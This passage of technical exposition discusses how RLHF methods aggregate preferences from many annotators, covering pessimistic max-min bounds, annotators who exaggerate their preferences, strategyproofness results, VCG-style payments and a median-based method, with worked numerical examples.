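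The theorem's factor A is larger than necessary. With high probability, each estimated margin is within B of the true one, so the learned policy's worst margin is at least minus twice the average penalty under the true winner p*. That average is proportional to Σ_a √p*(a) × √(C*/n). The theorem bounds each of the A square roots by 1, but because the probabilities sum to one, their square roots sum to at most √A. If p* puts all its probability on one response, the sum is 1 and the figure falls from 37 million to about 370,000. Even so, the method needs every party to compare the relevant pairs repeatedly, and a language model rarely produces the same long answer twice.

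A further theorem shows that the policy rarely outputs a response to which every party prefers some other response, provided each party's preferences are transitive. The bound on this probability falls only as n^(−1/4). Its hidden constant must depend on how strong the preference is, because no dataset of fixed size can reveal an arbitrarily weak one.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on one prompt with three responses and two parties, one of which supplied twice as many comparisons. The method's error fell towards zero as the data grew, while pooling all comparisons left a persistent error. Pooling gave one party twice the weight of the other, so the test shows the value of weighting parties equally more than the value of dropping rewards.

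### Annotators who misreport

So far we have assumed that annotators answer honestly. But the more consistently someone picks one response, the larger the inferred difference in reward, so anyone can exaggerate a preference by never picking the other response. If every member of the majority in the running example picked A 98% of the time instead of 88%, the fitted difference would rise from 2 to 4 and the average reward would favour A by 0.8 points.

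Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by choosing according to a false reward, whatever the others do. They show that neither the max-min method nor the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. In one example, two annotators have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), response a has features (½, ½) and response b has features (¾, 0). If both annotators report honestly, the utilitarian rule chooses a, which gives each of them ½. If the first annotator claims the weights (1, −1), the rule chooses b, which gives the first annotator ¾ and the second 0.

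#### Charging annotators for their influence

Park and colleagues propose payments to remove the incentive. Each annotator reports a probability for every response instead of picking one, and a pooling rule combines the reports. With α = 1, the rule averages the probabilities. In the running example, this gives A 53.6%, the same as pooled comparisons. With α = 0, the rule takes their geometric mean and rescales the result. This gives A 40.1%, the same as training on the average reward at β = 1 with a uniform reference policy.

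According to their Theorem 4.3, pooling probabilities this way is equivalent to Agg_α for every α if choices follow the Plackett–Luce model and everyone's rewards have a common lower bound. But a common lower bound is not enough, because if each type's worse response has a reward of zero and α = 1, A gets 53.6% when probabilities are pooled and 17.7% when rewards are combined. The two methods do agree if the exponentials of each person's rewards add up to the same total, which is another way to set the zero point of each person's rewards.

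The egalitarian version is easy to manipulate. Suppose one annotator reports 60% for the first of two answers and everyone else reports 20%. Taking the lowest report for each answer and rescaling gives the first answer a third of the probability. If the lone annotator reports 86.7% instead, the first answer gets exactly 60%, however many other annotators there are.

The payment rule adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. It assumes that an annotator's dissatisfaction is the distance between their own opinion and the pooled one, plus any payment. The mechanism chooses as the pooled opinion the x that minimizes the total distance to all reports. Each annotator then pays the amount by which including their report increases the total distance from the pooled opinion to the others' reports. An annotator's dissatisfaction, including the payment, therefore equals the total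 distance from x to their true opinion and the others' reports, minus a term they cannot affect. If they report honestly, the mechanism minimizes this total, so they do best by being honest whatever the others report.

For five annotators from the running example, three from the majority and two from the minority, the best x under the distance KL(x ‖ report) is the geometric pool. Each minority annotator pays 0.40 and each majority annotator pays 0.16. If a minority annotator exaggerated by doubling their log-odds, the probability of A would fall from 40% to 23% and their dissatisfaction would fall from 0.95 to 0.40. But their payment would rise from 0.40 to 1.27, leaving them worse off overall.

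The charges are highest for people whose honest opinions differ most from everyone else's, which could discourage minorities from taking part. The mechanism also assumes that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes or a company through lower pay, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

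#### The cost of honesty without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments, any strategyproof method with k labelers loses at least (k − 1)/k in average reward in the worst case, on a scale where the best policy achieves about 1. More data do not reduce this loss. The proof translates the problem into voting and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following a randomly chosen labeler is also strategyproof, but it is no better in the worst case. For example, if each of ten labelers values their own favourite response at 1, a shared compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0, following a random labeler gives an average reward of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.9.

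The median method, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this result by restricting the problem. It takes the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature. It also requires the policies' average features to fill a box, so a policy can change one feature without changing the others. If the weights were known exactly, the best policy would push each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight. Each labeler could affect only these signs, and honest reporting would serve them best.

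When the weights are estimated, a labeler can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler and κ is the labeler's worst coverage coefficient over all policies. The welfare bound given earlier has one term that shrinks as √(d/k) and another that grows with k, the number of labelers. It holds if labelers are honest or follow any weakly dominant strategy. If all labelers have the same reward, the first term disappears but the second still grows with k, so adding labelers who agree makes the bound worse.

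The term √(d/k) comes from the distance between the median and the average weight. It shrinks only if the two converge as more labelers join, which happens when weights are spread symmetrically around their mean. In the running example, if A has one unit more than B of a single feature, the median weight is 2 and the average is −0.4, regardless of the number of labelers. The method therefore chooses A and loses 0.4 points on average, the same loss as pooled training without a KL penalty. The median discourages exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores the strong minority preference that makes B the better response.
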